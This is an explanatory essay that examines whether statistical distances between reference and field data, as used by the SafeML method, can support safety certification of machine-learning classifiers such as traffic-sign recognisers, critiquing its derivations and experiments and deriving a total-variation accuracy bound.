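# Statistical distance estimates as evidence for the safety certification of machine-learning classifiers

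## The argument from distance to certificate

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "stop" or "60 km/h" for a picture of a road sign. A machine-learning classifier learns to do this from examples that people have already labelled with the correct class. Before it is used in a car or an aircraft, its maker usually has to convince a regulator that it is safe enough, mainly by testing it on other labelled examples. Once it is in use, most inputs come without labels, so nobody can count its mistakes directly.

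One proposed way around this uses a statistical distance, a number that measures how far apart two probability distributions or two samples of data are. If the pictures that a car's camera collects this month are statistically close to those on which the classifier passed its test, its accuracy this month may be close to its test accuracy. The best-known method of this kind is SafeML, which Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues introduced in *SafeML* (2020). They present it as a procedure to "certify the ML algorithm during operation", and they also expect distance measures to contribute to "certification arguments". According to *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025), engineers have applied SafeML to network intrusion, robotics and the inspection of wind turbine blades, and a German industry specification on uncertainty in machine learning,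 DIN SPEC 92005, cites it.

### A sign classifier crosses a border

A regulator might approve a sign classifier for German roads, and its owners might then start driving in Austria. The two countries' signs mean mostly the same things, and a person who knows one set can read the other at once. *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß, 2021) tested whether neural networks can too. The researchers inserted the German and Austrian pictograms for 24 prohibition and warning signs into the same photographs, added identical blur, noise and rain to both versions, and trained networks on one country's pictograms at a time. The networks trained on German pictograms correctly classified 98.85% of new German images and 82.03% of the Austrian ones.

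The size of the drop does not predict how a real car would perform, because the images were synthetic and deliberately hard, and commercial systems learn from more than one country's signs. The concentration of errors in a few classes is more informative. The four worst of the 24 classes produced about three-fifths of all errors on Austrian images, and accuracy on one of them, the sign for trucks with trailers, was 1.13%.

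Training on signs from all over the world shrinks the loss but does not make it predictable. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on ten sets of signs. They kept each set out of the training data and, if the set came from a particular region, also excluded other images from that region. Every model averaged above 87%, and the best reached 93.5%. But ResNet50, a standard image network, scored 95.1% on Belgian signs and 84.6% on Polish ones, so a manufacturer can't infer a classifier's score in one country from its average.

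The *reference data* are the labelled German images, for both training and testing. The *field data* are the pictures that the camera takes in Austria, which normally come without labels. *Measured accuracy* is the share of correct answers on a sample whose correct labels are known. Maletzky and his co-authors could measure the 82.03% because they had made the Austrian images themselves. *Estimated accuracy* is a figure inferred without labels for the sample, such as one that a carmaker infers for its unlabelled Austrian footage.

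A *hazardous error* is a misclassification that can lead to harm, and many misclassifications are not hazardous. In *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues applied a later version of SafeML to German traffic signs and considered the 60 km/h sign in particular. If the classifier reads the limit as lower, the car may obstruct the road, while reading it as higher makes the car more likely to hit a pedestrian. Their classifier had a measured accuracy of 97.97% over all signs and correctly classified 435 of the 450 test images of the 60 km/h sign. The 15 errors lower the accuracy figure equally, whatever each would have led to on the road. Near-total failure on the truck-and-trailer sign would hardly matter for a passenger car, though it might matter a good deal for a truck.

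### How the data can shift

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the distributions that the reference data and the field data are drawn from. How a shift affects accuracy depends on which part of the joint distribution of an image x and its correct label y has changed.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the distribution of correct labels for a given input, p(y|x), does not. The Austrian pictograms are an example, since the drawings are new but their meanings are the same. Larger differences exist elsewhere. A road-sign text from the United Nations (2021) allows a triangular warning sign to have either a white or a yellow background, and *TSCLIP* (2024), a study of signs from ten regions, points to "no overtaking" signs in China and America that follow their own patterns. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg,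 Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that every kind of input that occurs in the field must also have had some chance of occurring in the reference data. If this condition holds, an analyst can calculate the new accuracy by reweighting the old results, counting each reference image more or less heavily according to how common its kind is in the field. Reweighting can't account for a pictogram that appears on no German sign, because there are no old results for it.

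*Label shift* means that the class frequencies, p(y), change while the appearance of each class, p(x|y), stays the same. Suppose the German test images came mostly from motorways and the Austrian cars drive mostly through villages. Warnings of children and of pedestrian crossings become more common, but suppose for simplicity that they look the same. If the classifier is right on 90% of those warnings and 99% of everything else, and their share rises from 10% to 40%, accuracy falls from 98.1% to 95.4%.

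*Concept shift* is a change in p(y|x), so that the same input has a different correct label. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) covers the approval of speed assistance, which determines the speed limit and then warns the driver or holds the car to it. The regulation has a category for speed-limit signs that show no number. A sign for the start of a motorway, for example, can stand for whatever limit national law sets there. Nothing shifts at the border for a classifier that only has to output "motorway", but one that has to output the limit can need different answers for the same picture in Germany and Austria. The regulation handles this outside the image, by having the system detect the country or letting the driver select it, and the Commission's *Catalogue of road signs* (2021) lists the expected reading for each sign by country. A distance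 between the German and Austrian images would not reveal this shift. If the change of meaning were the only difference between the countries, the distance would be zero, but a classifier that kept giving the German answer would be wrong at every such sign in Austria.

### Certificates and safety cases

A safety certificate is a decision that the risk from a system is acceptable for a stated use under stated operating conditions. It does not promise that the system makes no mistakes. The *certifier* is the authority or independent body that makes the decision. Certifiers for aircraft include the Federal Aviation Administration in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (Durand, Dubois and Moss, *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, 2023). For cars in the EU, the certifiers are the type-approval authorities.

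*Operating conditions* are the declared range of situations in which the classifier may work. Durand and his co-authors want the applicant to list them exhaustively (location, weather, time of day, type of runway), along with the proportions in which they should occur. The proportions matter because, as in the village example, the same classifier has a different accuracy on a different mix of situations. A certificate for Germany therefore does not cover Austria. Such a narrow certificate would be unusual in the EU, where the law requires speed assistance to work on public roads throughout the Union. However, a bus for local service may have a system that works only in its own country or region, and its certificate of conformity must then include a remark to that effect.

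The reasoning behind a certificate often takes the form of a *safety case*. BSI's *safety case* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is "acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment". The entry in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* is stricter and requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Test results alone don't meet either definition. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues insist that the argument must explain how the evidence supports the claim, and they separate it from a second argument about why anyone should have confidence in the first. A distance could be used in either argument. A manufacturer might offer it as direct evidence that the classifier's failures are rare enough, or as a reason for confidence that the original test conditions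 still resemble the real ones, which is a weaker claim.

A distance to field data also cannot support a first approval unless the manufacturer runs a trial beforehand, because field data exist only once the classifier is in use or on trial. For example, nobody can compute the distance to Austrian field data before a car with a camera has driven in Austria. Approval before use rests on labelled tests. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021) describes a routine in which engineers compare predictions with labels and release the classifier if the results satisfy them. During use, a *runtime monitor* can watch the classifier and trigger a safe response, such as handing control to the driver, when some limit is crossed.

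Labelling the pictures from a trial would give a measured accuracy. The distance is appealing because it needs only unlabelled pictures, which the trial collects anyway. Garg and his co-authors call fresh labels from the field prohibitively expensive and slow to collect, especially when conditions keep changing and the labels go out of date. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) adds that some labels are hard to obtain at any price. Its example is a classifier that can overrule a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre. If the classifier makes the car brake and nothing bad happens, the log doesn't show whether braking was necessary, and analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. Road signs are easier to label because a person can look at the stored picture, but there are a great many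 pictures to look at.

### The four premises

Let P be the distribution behind the reference data and Q the distribution of inputs in the operation that the certificate is to cover. D(P, Q) is the true distance between them, and D̂ is the distance that somebody computes from two finite samples. A(P) and A(Q) are the classifier's accuracies under each. The argument then needs four premises:

1. Representativeness: the field sample stands for Q, the operation that the certifier is being asked to approve.
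2. Estimation: the computed distance is close to the true one, so that D̂ differs from D(P, Q) by no more than a known margin e.
3. Link: the distance fixes or bounds the change in accuracy. In the bounding version, A(P) − A(Q) ≤ g(D(P, Q)) for some known function g that never falls as the distance grows.
4. Harm: if A(Q) is at least some level a, the risk of harm is acceptable for the stated use.

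The first three premises imply that A(Q) ≥ A(P) − g(D̂ + e). If the right-hand side is at least a, the fourth gives the conclusion the certifier needs. The argument is valid, so any dispute must be about the premises, each of which can be false while the other three hold.

Representativeness fails if the Austrian sample consists of motorway driving in July and the certificate is meant to cover the whole country all year. The distance may be correct for July but give the certifier no information about snow on signs in January. Estimation is a narrower, statistical problem. Two samples from the same source differ by chance, so a distance above zero does not necessarily mean that anything has changed, and a small sample can miss a real change.

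Theory challenges the link premise more than any other. Garg and his co-authors accept that detecting a shift in the inputs is possible, if difficult. They also prove that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift, because unlabelled inputs alone do not determine the correct labels. In the motorway sign example, the distance is zero, so any sensible g would allow no loss of accuracy, yet accuracy falls. Anyone who relies on the link must therefore assume something about the kind of shift, and a certifier can fairly ask what that assumption is and who checked it.

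Even an exact value of A(Q) would not establish the harm premise, because accuracy gives every error the same weight. Salako and Muhammad give an example in which the overruling classifier makes 50,000 decisions, with two needless interventions and two missed ones, for an accuracy of 99.992%. Its accuracy would be the same with four needless interventions or with four missed ones, though the latter is presumably a much worse record. They find that an assessor who has only the total number of failures can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to use it cautiously. An estimated accuracy doesn't distinguish between types of error either, and it also introduces estimation error.

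### Detecting change, estimating accuracy, showing safety

Much of the appeal of distance measures comes from conflating three claims that need different support. Suppose the distance jumps when the German cars enter Austria. The first claim is that the new pictures differ from the reference data. This is a claim about change, and for the stretch of road in the sample it needs only the estimation premise. The second is that the classifier is now right about 82% of the time. This is a claim about accuracy, and extending it to Austrian driving in general also requires the representativeness and link premises. The third claim, that the cars are still acceptably safe or no longer are, needs all four premises.

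Establishing one claim does not establish the next. A large change can be harmless. Aslansefat and his co-authors acknowledge in the original SafeML paper that some classifiers tolerate a certain amount of shift, which limits what a distance can show about their performance. Accuracy can also fall with no visible change, as with the motorway sign. Even with a correct accuracy estimate of 82%, a certifier would not know whether the 18% of errors involved truck-and-trailer signs in front of passenger cars or speed limits outside schools.

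## How SafeML turns a distance into an accuracy estimate

Aslansefat and colleagues built SafeML so that the system around a running classifier could estimate the classifier's accuracy and act on the estimate. This requires a rule for converting a distance into an accuracy, which is a concrete form of the link premise. Statisticians have measured distances between samples for about a century, so the conversion is the new part of the method, and it is also the source of most of the difficulties.

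### The procedure

Before the classifier goes into use, engineers record how each feature's values are distributed within each class of the reference data, whose labels they trust. A feature is one measured property of an input, such as the duration of a network connection or the brightness of a pixel. The engineers record each distribution as an *empirical cumulative distribution function* (ECDF), which gives, for every value, the share of the sample at or below it. If a quarter of the "stop" images have a brightness of 0.1 or less at some pixel, that pixel's ECDF for the "stop" class equals 0.25 at 0.1. The later traffic-sign study has 43 kinds of sign and images of 30 by 30 pixels in three colours, which comes to 116,100 functions.

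Once the classifier is in use, the monitoring software works through a cycle. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022), in *Keep your Distance*, describe most of it more clearly than the original paper does:

1. Collect unlabelled inputs in a buffer until there are enough for a comparison.
2. Run the classifier on them and group them by the class it predicts.
3. Compute the ECDF of each feature in each group.
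4. Compute the distance between each of these ECDFs and the stored one for the same feature and class.
5. Convert the distances into an estimated accuracy.
6. If the field data are close to the reference data, carry on. If they are somewhat too far away, collect more inputs and repeat the comparison. If they are much too far away, switch to another method or hand over to a human.

A car that has just crossed into Austria would fill its buffer with pictures of signs, sort them by predicted class and compare each group with the German pictures of that class. Depending on the result, it would keep driving, gather more pictures or ask the driver to take the wheel. The engineers have to choose the buffer size and the thresholds between the three outcomes, and Farhad and colleagues point out that the earlier SafeML papers give no guidance on either.

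SafeML builds the stored ECDFs from pictures grouped by their correct labels, but it groups new pictures by the classifier's predictions, which Aslansefat and colleagues call "untrusted labels". If the classifier mistakes Austrian truck-and-trailer signs for some other sign, those pictures end up in the other sign's group and change its ECDFs. Misclassification can therefore raise the distance even when the inputs have not shifted. This could help the method detect mistakes without needing correct labels for the new pictures. But the mistakes won't affect the distance if the misplaced pictures happen to have the same feature values as the ones that belong in the group.

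### The distances

All the ECDF-based distances compare two curves, F for the reference sample and H for the field sample. The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance* is the largest vertical gap between them, the maximum of |F(x) − H(x)| over all values x. In an example from SafeML's online documentation, the trusted values are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the observed values are 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45.

| Value x | Share of trusted values ≤ x | Share of observed values ≤ x | Gap |
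|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.45 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The largest gap is 0.25, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is 0.25.

*A new ECDF Two-Sample Test Statistic* (Dowd, 2020) describes the other distances. The *Kuiper distance* adds the largest gap in one direction (F above H) to the largest gap in the other (H above F). In the example, H never rises above F, so the Kuiper distance is also 0.25. It exceeds the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance when the curves cross, as they do when one sample is more spread out than the other.

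The *Anderson-Darling distance* divides every gap by K(x)(1 − K(x)), where K is the ECDF of the two samples pooled, and adds up the results. This gives more weight to gaps near the two ends of the range, where ECDFs vary less by chance and a gap is therefore stronger evidence of a difference. Dowd's version, which adds absolute gaps instead of squared gaps as in the classical definition, gives about 6.70 for the example.

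The *Wasserstein distance* is the area between the curves. Here it is 0.05, exactly how far each number has moved, so it depends on the unit of measurement. If the values were lengths in metres, converting them to centimetres would raise it to 5. The combined Wasserstein-Anderson-Darling measure is also an area, but with the Anderson-Darling weights, and is about 0.34.

One pair of samples thus has distances of 0.25, 0.25, 6.70, 0.05 and 0.34, and none is an accuracy, because nothing has been classified yet. Subtracting the distance from 1 gives 0.75 for Kolmogorov-Smirnov, 0.95 for Wasserstein and an impossible −5.70 for Anderson-Darling. Aslansefat and colleagues note that such distances do not always lie between zero and one and that some "need a coefficient to be adjusted" before they can be used to estimate accuracy. They don't give the coefficients or explain how to find them. SafeML's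 *Python API reference* lists functions for the distances and their p-values, but none that converts a distance into an accuracy.

The distances also differ in which shifts they detect well. In simulations with 50 values per sample, Dowd found that the Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Kuiper tests were worse than the others at detecting a change in the mean, though Kuiper did comparatively well when only the spread changed. The choice of distance therefore affects which shifts the monitor will be slow to detect.

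### From overlapping classes to field data

The derivation begins with the textbook problem of classifying a machine's state as normal or abnormal from a single measurement. The two classes have overlapping measurements, so any threshold misclassifies some cases. Let w₁ and w₂ be the frequencies of the classes, and p₁(x) and p₂(x) the densities of the measurement within each. The lowest error rate any decision rule can reach is the integral of min(w₁p₁(x), w₂p₂(x)) over all x.

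This integral is often hard to compute, but the smaller of two positive numbers a and b is never more than a^λ · b^(1−λ), for any λ between 0 and 1. Replacing the minimum by that product gives the *Chernoff bound*:

lowest error ≤ w₁^λ · w₂^(1−λ) · ∫ p₁(x)^λ p₂(x)^(1−λ) dx

With λ = ½ it becomes the *Bhattacharyya bound*, √(w₁w₂) · ρ, where ρ = ∫ √(p₁(x)p₂(x)) dx measures the overlap and runs from 0 for classes that never overlap to 1 for identical ones. Aslansefat and colleagues take λ = ½ for simplicity and subtract the bound from 1 (their equation 12):

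P(correct) = 1 − √(w₁w₂) · ρ

They argue that a bound above the real error is acceptable, because overestimating the error does not endanger anyone.

Both bounds are sound, and Nielsen (2014) derives them in *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means*. But they limit the error of the best possible rule, and the classifier in the car may be much worse. One example is XOR, a dataset used in the SafeML experiments. In the two-dimensional version of mlbench's *Continuous XOR Benchmark Problem*, the inputs are spread evenly over a square centred on zero. The upper right and lower left quarters form one class, and the remaining quarters form the other. The classes do not overlap, so ρ is 0 and the bound on the error is 0, but a classifier that can only separate them with a straight line through the centre is wrong half the time.

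The next step has a more serious problem. Aslansefat and colleagues replace the two classes in the formula with the reference data and the field data for one class, which changes the task the formula describes. For German and Austrian stop signs, it now limits how often the best possible method would be wrong about which country a picture came from. It gives no information about whether the classifier recognises a stop sign. A large distance is also now supposed to be a warning, whereas a large distance between two classes makes classification easy.

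The formula is easiest to check when the two distributions are identical. If the field data match the reference data perfectly, ρ is 1, and with equal frequencies of one half the formula gives P(correct) = 1 − ½ = 0.5. This is the correct probability of identifying which dataset a picture came from, because a judge facing identical datasets can only guess. Nielsen uses the same case as a sanity check and also gets an error of one half. Aslansefat and his co-authors, however, write that the error "should be equal to one while P(correct) should be zero". Their formula would produce those values only if both frequencies were 1, but the frequencies must add up to 1. Neither 0 nor 0.5 fits their own procedure, which treats a perfect match as the best reason to go on trusting the classifier.

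To get from densities to ECDFs, they return to two classes of equal frequency with a threshold T between them. Writing F₁ and F₂ for the cumulative distribution functions of the classes, they obtain (equation 13):

P(error) = 1 − (F₂(T) − F₁(T))

A factor of one half is missing, because each class supplies only half of the cases. Without it, two identical classes would have an error rate of 100%. Then comes the Kolmogorov-Smirnov step (equation 14):

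P(error) ≈ the largest value of F₂(x) − F₁(x)

As the difference grows, the error falls in equation 13 but rises in equation 14. If the largest difference is 0.25, as in the hand calculation, and the threshold is placed where it occurs, equation 13 gives an error of 0.75, or 0.375 with the missing factor of ½ restored, while equation 14 gives 0.25. If the difference is 1, equation 13 gives 0 and equation 14 gives 1. The paper shows no step that turns one equation into the other.

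In Equation 14, the estimated error rises with distance, as a monitor needs, and the equation is a reasonable rule of thumb to try. But it does not follow from the Chernoff bound, so it lacks the bound's guarantee, and experiments are needed to show whether it works.

### Results on synthetic data

The first experiments used XOR and two other artificial datasets, Spiral and Circle, each with two features and two classes. Aslansefat and colleagues used 80% of each dataset for training and testing and 20% for validation, with ten-fold cross-validation, which repeats the training and measurement on ten different divisions of the data. They tried five kinds of classifier. A decision tree, a random forest (many decision trees whose predictions are combined by vote), nearest neighbours and a support vector machine all handled XOR well. The fifth, linear discriminant analysis, separates classes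 with a straight line, so it fits XOR poorly.

For XOR they published the estimates next to the lowest and the average measured accuracy over the ten folds:

| Classifier | Lowest measured | Average measured | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Kuiper | Anderson-Darling | Wasserstein | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant | 0.508 | 0.591 | 0.772 | 0.771 | 0.903 | 0.755 | 0.986 |
| Decision tree | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.928 | 0.922 | 0.988 | 0.925 | 0.995 |
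| Nearest neighbours | 0.975 | 0.987 | 0.931 | 0.913 | 0.993 | 0.959 | 0.997 |
| Support vector machine | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.931 | 0.918 | 0.993 | 0.958 | 0.997 |
| Random forest | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.930 | 0.911 | 0.993 | 0.958 | 0.997 |

For the random forest, the Anderson-Darling and combined estimates are within half a percentage point of the lowest measured accuracy, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov estimate is about seven points too low. The four good classifiers are a weak test of these estimates, because their accuracies are so similar that a guess of 98% for each, made without looking at any data, would have been within two points every time.

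Every estimate is far too high for the linear discriminant, the only classifier in the table that a safety engineer would want to flag. It was right 51% of the time in its worst fold and 59% on average, but the estimates ranged from 76% to 99%. A car that acted on the combined estimate would have kept driving with a classifier little better than chance. All five distances did rank the linear discriminant below the other classifiers, so they carried some information about relative quality.

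An exact calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the straight line is the vertical axis, and the classifier assigns everything to the right of it to one class. The true members of that class have horizontal positions spread evenly from −1 to 1, but the points assigned to it have only positions from 0 to 1. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance for horizontal position is therefore 0.5. For vertical position the two distributions are the same, so the distance is 0. The average distance is 0.25, and subtracting it from one gives an estimated accuracy of 0.75, although the true accuracy is 0.50. Any other straight line through the centre gives the same estimated and true accuracy. The paper does not state how the team calculated its estimates, but 0.75 is close to the 0.772 that they report.

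A more extreme case in XOR is a classifier that swaps the two classes and so is wrong about every input. The two classes have the same distribution of horizontal positions and the same distribution of vertical positions, so every distance between the true members of a class and the predicted ones is zero. Estimating accuracy as one minus the distance would give this classifier 100%. This happens because SafeML compares one feature at a time, and in XOR the class depends entirely on how the features combine.

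Aslansefat and colleagues conclude that the distances "can provide estimated upper error bounds". An upper bound on error is a lower bound on accuracy, so such an estimate must not exceed the measured accuracy. In the XOR results, 12 of the 25 ECDF-based estimates exceed the lowest measured accuracy, and 10 also exceed the average. The team notes that the Anderson-Darling and combined measures "significantly overestimate" the linear discriminant's accuracy, but still ranks them, along with Wasserstein, as the best overall on XOR.

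The Bhattacharyya estimate follows most directly from the original derivation, and it did worst on the good classifiers, putting all four at about 0.50. It gave 0.155 for the linear discriminant, which the published formula cannot produce. Frequencies that add up to 1 have a geometric mean of at most one half, so P(correct) can never fall below 0.5. The figures must come from a different calculation from the one in the paper.

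For Spiral and Circle, the paper gives only the absolute difference between each estimate and the lowest measured accuracy. The missing sign is what matters most for safety, because an estimate that is too low may cause an unnecessary handover, while one that is too high keeps a failing classifier in charge. The absolute differences follow the same pattern as on XOR. For nearest neighbours, the support vector machine and the random forest, no ECDF-based estimate was off by more than eight points. For the linear discriminant, the errors ranged from 9 to 53 points on Spiral and from 25 to 50 on Circle.

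Aslansefat and his co-authors conclude that the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance was the most effective overall. Its estimates were off by an average of 8.2 points across the three datasets and five classifiers. Wasserstein was also off by 8.2 and Kuiper by 8.3, so the synthetic results give hardly any reason to prefer one of the three. Anderson-Darling was off by 10.2 points and the combined measure by 13.7.

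### Results on network traffic

The team also used CICIDS2017, a labelled dataset of simulated network traffic from one working week. Monday has only harmless traffic, and the other days include attacks. From Wednesday's data, which contain several kinds of denial-of-service attack, they drew 70% at random for training and testing and estimated accuracy on the rest. They repeated this 100 times and used box plots to compare the distances with the measured accuracy. They judged that Kuiper and Wasserstein performed best on Wednesday's data and the Chernoff measure worst. On Thursday's data, which include attacks on websites, they judged that Kolmogorov-Smirnov also performed well, although the results varied more from run to run. The classifier performed poorly on the rarest of Thursday's four classes.

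Later papers cite this work for a correlation between distance and accuracy, which Farhad and colleagues, for instance, describe as negative. The original paper's box plots do compare distance with accuracy, but in their correlation analysis Aslansefat and colleagues used the distances and the class numbers, which are codes from one upwards for each type of traffic. These codes are arbitrary, and numbering the attacks in a different order would give a different coefficient. The reported p-values of zero suggest that distances differ between types of traffic, but they do not show whether distance correlates with accuracy.

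None of these experiments tests accuracy after a shift. Each one randomly splits a single dataset into the reference data and the sample that stands in for field data, so the two differ only by chance. If the team followed its own procedure, the distances must have come from chance and from the classifier's mistakes in the grouping step. The experiments can therefore test only whether mistakes affect the ECDFs when conditions stay the same, and ordinary labelled tests already give the accuracy in that case. The dataset would have allowed a harder test, such as training a classifier to separate harmless from malicious traffic on Wednesday's data and testing it on Thursday's, which contains a different kind of attack.

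One small demonstration in the paper does involve a change over time. The team took 1,500 samples of one class from Wednesday as a reference and slid a window of the same size along the rest of the day. The average distance rose and fell as the type of traffic changed. It responded less to one attack type, and another had too few samples to register in a window that large. This is decent evidence for a claim that the traffic has changed, but the demonstration includes no accuracy figures.

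### What the developers claim for it

Aslansefat and colleagues call their study early and its findings preliminary, and they list two limitations. The first is that SafeML so far works only for classifiers, though they expect it to extend to other kinds of machine learning. The second is that some classifiers tolerate a shift. They try to turn this into an advantage by suggesting that the distances could serve as "additional confirmation of the robustness" in a certification argument. That might work, but only with more data than SafeML uses, because showing that a classifier has stayed accurate despite a large distance requires labels to measure its accuracy.

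Elsewhere, the paper makes a bolder claim about certification. It says the system runs "with assured ML-accuracy based on the distance estimation" in the normal state of the procedure meant to certify the classifier during operation. The estimates provide no such assurance, because they were 25 to 48 points too high for the one poor classifier on XOR. The project's current documentation is far more cautious. It describes SafeML as an experimental research implementation, "not a safety certification", and tells users to validate the buffer size, thresholds and responses for their own system.

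In their later traffic-sign study, SafeML's developers, Aslansefat and colleagues, also concede that the first version "is not always successful" and could not handle images. They adapted it by treating every pixel as a feature and discarding distances that might be due to chance. They then compared estimated with measured accuracy for five of the 43 German signs, chosen because they matter for safety. The Wasserstein distance gave the best estimate in most cases. For the "yield" sign, its estimate was less accurate than the lower end of a Wilson interval, a standard margin of error around a measured accuracy. That interval is calculated without any distance between reference and field data, so using the distance made the estimate for this sign worse. The images again came from the benchmark's own test set.

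### Driving data

In *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*, Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist moved from benchmarks to real street images. They used nuImages, a collection of 93,000 annotated camera scenes with 23 object classes, including pedestrians, vehicles and barriers. They cut out the annotated objects and trained AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, to classify them. Since the official test images have no annotations, they made a test set by splitting the validation images at random. For each class, they then measured accuracy, computed five ECDF-based distances between the training and test images, and checked whether accuracy varied with distance.

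Accuracy averaged 91% and ranged from 76% to 98%. Movable barriers, the class with the lowest accuracy, also had notably large distances, and the researchers conclude that distance and accuracy correlate on complex data too. They present the distances only as plots and give no correlation coefficient. They also write in their discussion that the distance is greater "even if the accuracy of the classification is better", which is hard to reconcile with the result for movable barriers.

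Bergler and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the barriers. The class groups together objects that look quite different, which makes it hard to learn whatever happens in the field. Variety within a class can both lower its accuracy and raise its distance, even when nothing changes between training and use. Comparing 23 classes in one set of conditions therefore reveals little about how a single class is affected when conditions change. The researchers set out to learn how to notice early that a classifier no longer fits its surroundings. The cars that recorded the images had driven in two cities, so splitting the data by city would have addressed that question more closely. Bergler and colleagues add that their implementation was too slow to run in a moving car and that suitable thresholds were still missing.

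Their study extends the evidence to photographs from real streets. Farhad and colleagues found a related pattern in a driving simulator. They trained models to distinguish safe, moderate and dangerous driving styles, and the samples that a model misclassified lay further from the training data than those it classified correctly. This supports the weaker claim that unfamiliar inputs are more likely to cause errors, but it does not provide a way to convert distance into accuracy. The researchers also needed the correct labels to tell which samples the model had misclassified.

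Some of SafeML's developers have since used it without an accuracy estimate. In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, vehicles in a simulated convoy read speed-limit signs, and SafeML compares the incoming images with the training data by Wasserstein distance. It outputs a single flag that marks the input as within or outside the training distribution. A separate probabilistic model combines this flag with the predicted sign, the vehicle's speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the quality of the sensor readings, then selects a response, from normal driving to a fallback mode.

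## What a distance can prove about accuracy

The bounding version of the link premise needs a known function g such that accuracy falls by at most g(D) when the distance is D. SafeML's formulas do not provide one, because its derivation fails at the step from the Chernoff bound to the Kolmogorov-Smirnov estimate. A short proof from probability theory gives such a function, but it uses a distance between inputs and labels taken together, and field data come without labels.

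### The total variation bound

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event. If 30% of the reference pictures show night scenes and 40% of the field pictures do, the distance is at least 0.10. It is larger if the probabilities of some other event differ by more. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no outcome in common.

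For a statement about accuracy, P and Q have to be joint distributions, so that each draw is an input together with its correct label. "The classifier gives the correct answer" is then an event like any other, with probability A(P) under P and A(Q) under Q. No event's probability can differ by more than the total variation distance, so

|A(P) − A(Q)| ≤ TV(P, Q)

Therefore g(D) = D. If a classifier has an accuracy of 0.98 on P, and Q is at a distance of 0.10 from P, the classifier's accuracy on Q is at least 0.88. The bound holds for any classifier and any kind of shift.

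Nobody can improve this guarantee without more information, because some shifts lower accuracy by the full distance. If new pictures replace a tenth of the old ones, and the classifier was right about every picture removed and is wrong about every picture added, its accuracy falls to exactly 0.88. Most shifts lower accuracy by much less. In the earlier village example, the share of warning signs rises from 10% to 40%, so the distance is 0.30 and the guaranteed accuracy is 0.681, while the true accuracy is 0.954.

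A small total variation distance gives a useful guarantee of accuracy, but a large one is compatible with almost any accuracy. If every Austrian pictogram has some detail that no German pictogram has, the event "this picture has an Austrian detail" has probability 0 in the German reference data and 1 in the Austrian field data. The distance is then 1, and the guaranteed minimum accuracy is zero. Yet the networks that Maletzky and his co-authors trained on German pictograms classified 82% of the Austrian images correctly.

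### What unlabelled pictures leave out

From unlabelled field data an analyst can at best learn the distance between the inputs, p(x) and q(x). It never exceeds the joint distance, because every event about the input alone is also an event about the input and its label. The two distances are equal under covariate shift, because the joint distance is then

TV(P, Q) = ½ ∫ Σ_y |p(x)p(y|x) − q(x)p(y|x)| dx = ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx

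If p(y|x) stays the same, the joint distance equals the input distance, because the label probabilities add up to 1 for every x. If p(y|x) changes, the joint distance can be larger, and how much larger cannot be determined from the inputs alone.

The speed-limit signs without a number are the extreme case. Suppose Germany and Austria have the same mix of pictures, a tenth of which show these signs, and the only difference between the countries is the limit that the signs indicate. In Germany the classifier's accuracy is 0.98, and it gets all of these signs right. In Austria it gives the German limit for each of them, so its accuracy drops to 0.88. The joint distance is 0.10, so the loss is as large as the bound permits. An analyst who put the input distance of zero into the bound would have wrongly guaranteed an accuracy of 0.98 in Austria, and neither more footage nor a better distance measure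 would have corrected the error.

### Why Kolmogorov-Smirnov cannot take its place

Even a certifier who assumes covariate shift needs the total variation distance between whole inputs. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is computed on one feature at a time and covers only events of the form "the value is at most x". Total variation is the largest difference over all events, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance can equal it but never exceed it. The Kuiper distance also covers intervals, but still not all events. Underestimating the distance is the dangerous error in a guarantee because it makes the promised accuracy too high.

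The Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Kuiper and Wasserstein distances can all be close to 0 when the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. For example, the brightness scale from 0 to 1 could be divided into 100 equal bands, with the reference pictures spread evenly over the odd-numbered bands and the field pictures over the even-numbered ones. The two cumulative curves are then never more than 0.02 apart, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Kuiper distances are both 0.02, and the Wasserstein distance is 0.01. A classifier that is right in every odd band and wrong in every even one has an accuracy of 0 in the field, but putting 0.02 into the bound would guarantee it an accuracy of at least 0.98 there. A guarantee for all classifiers has to cover this one, even though no engineer would build it on purpose.

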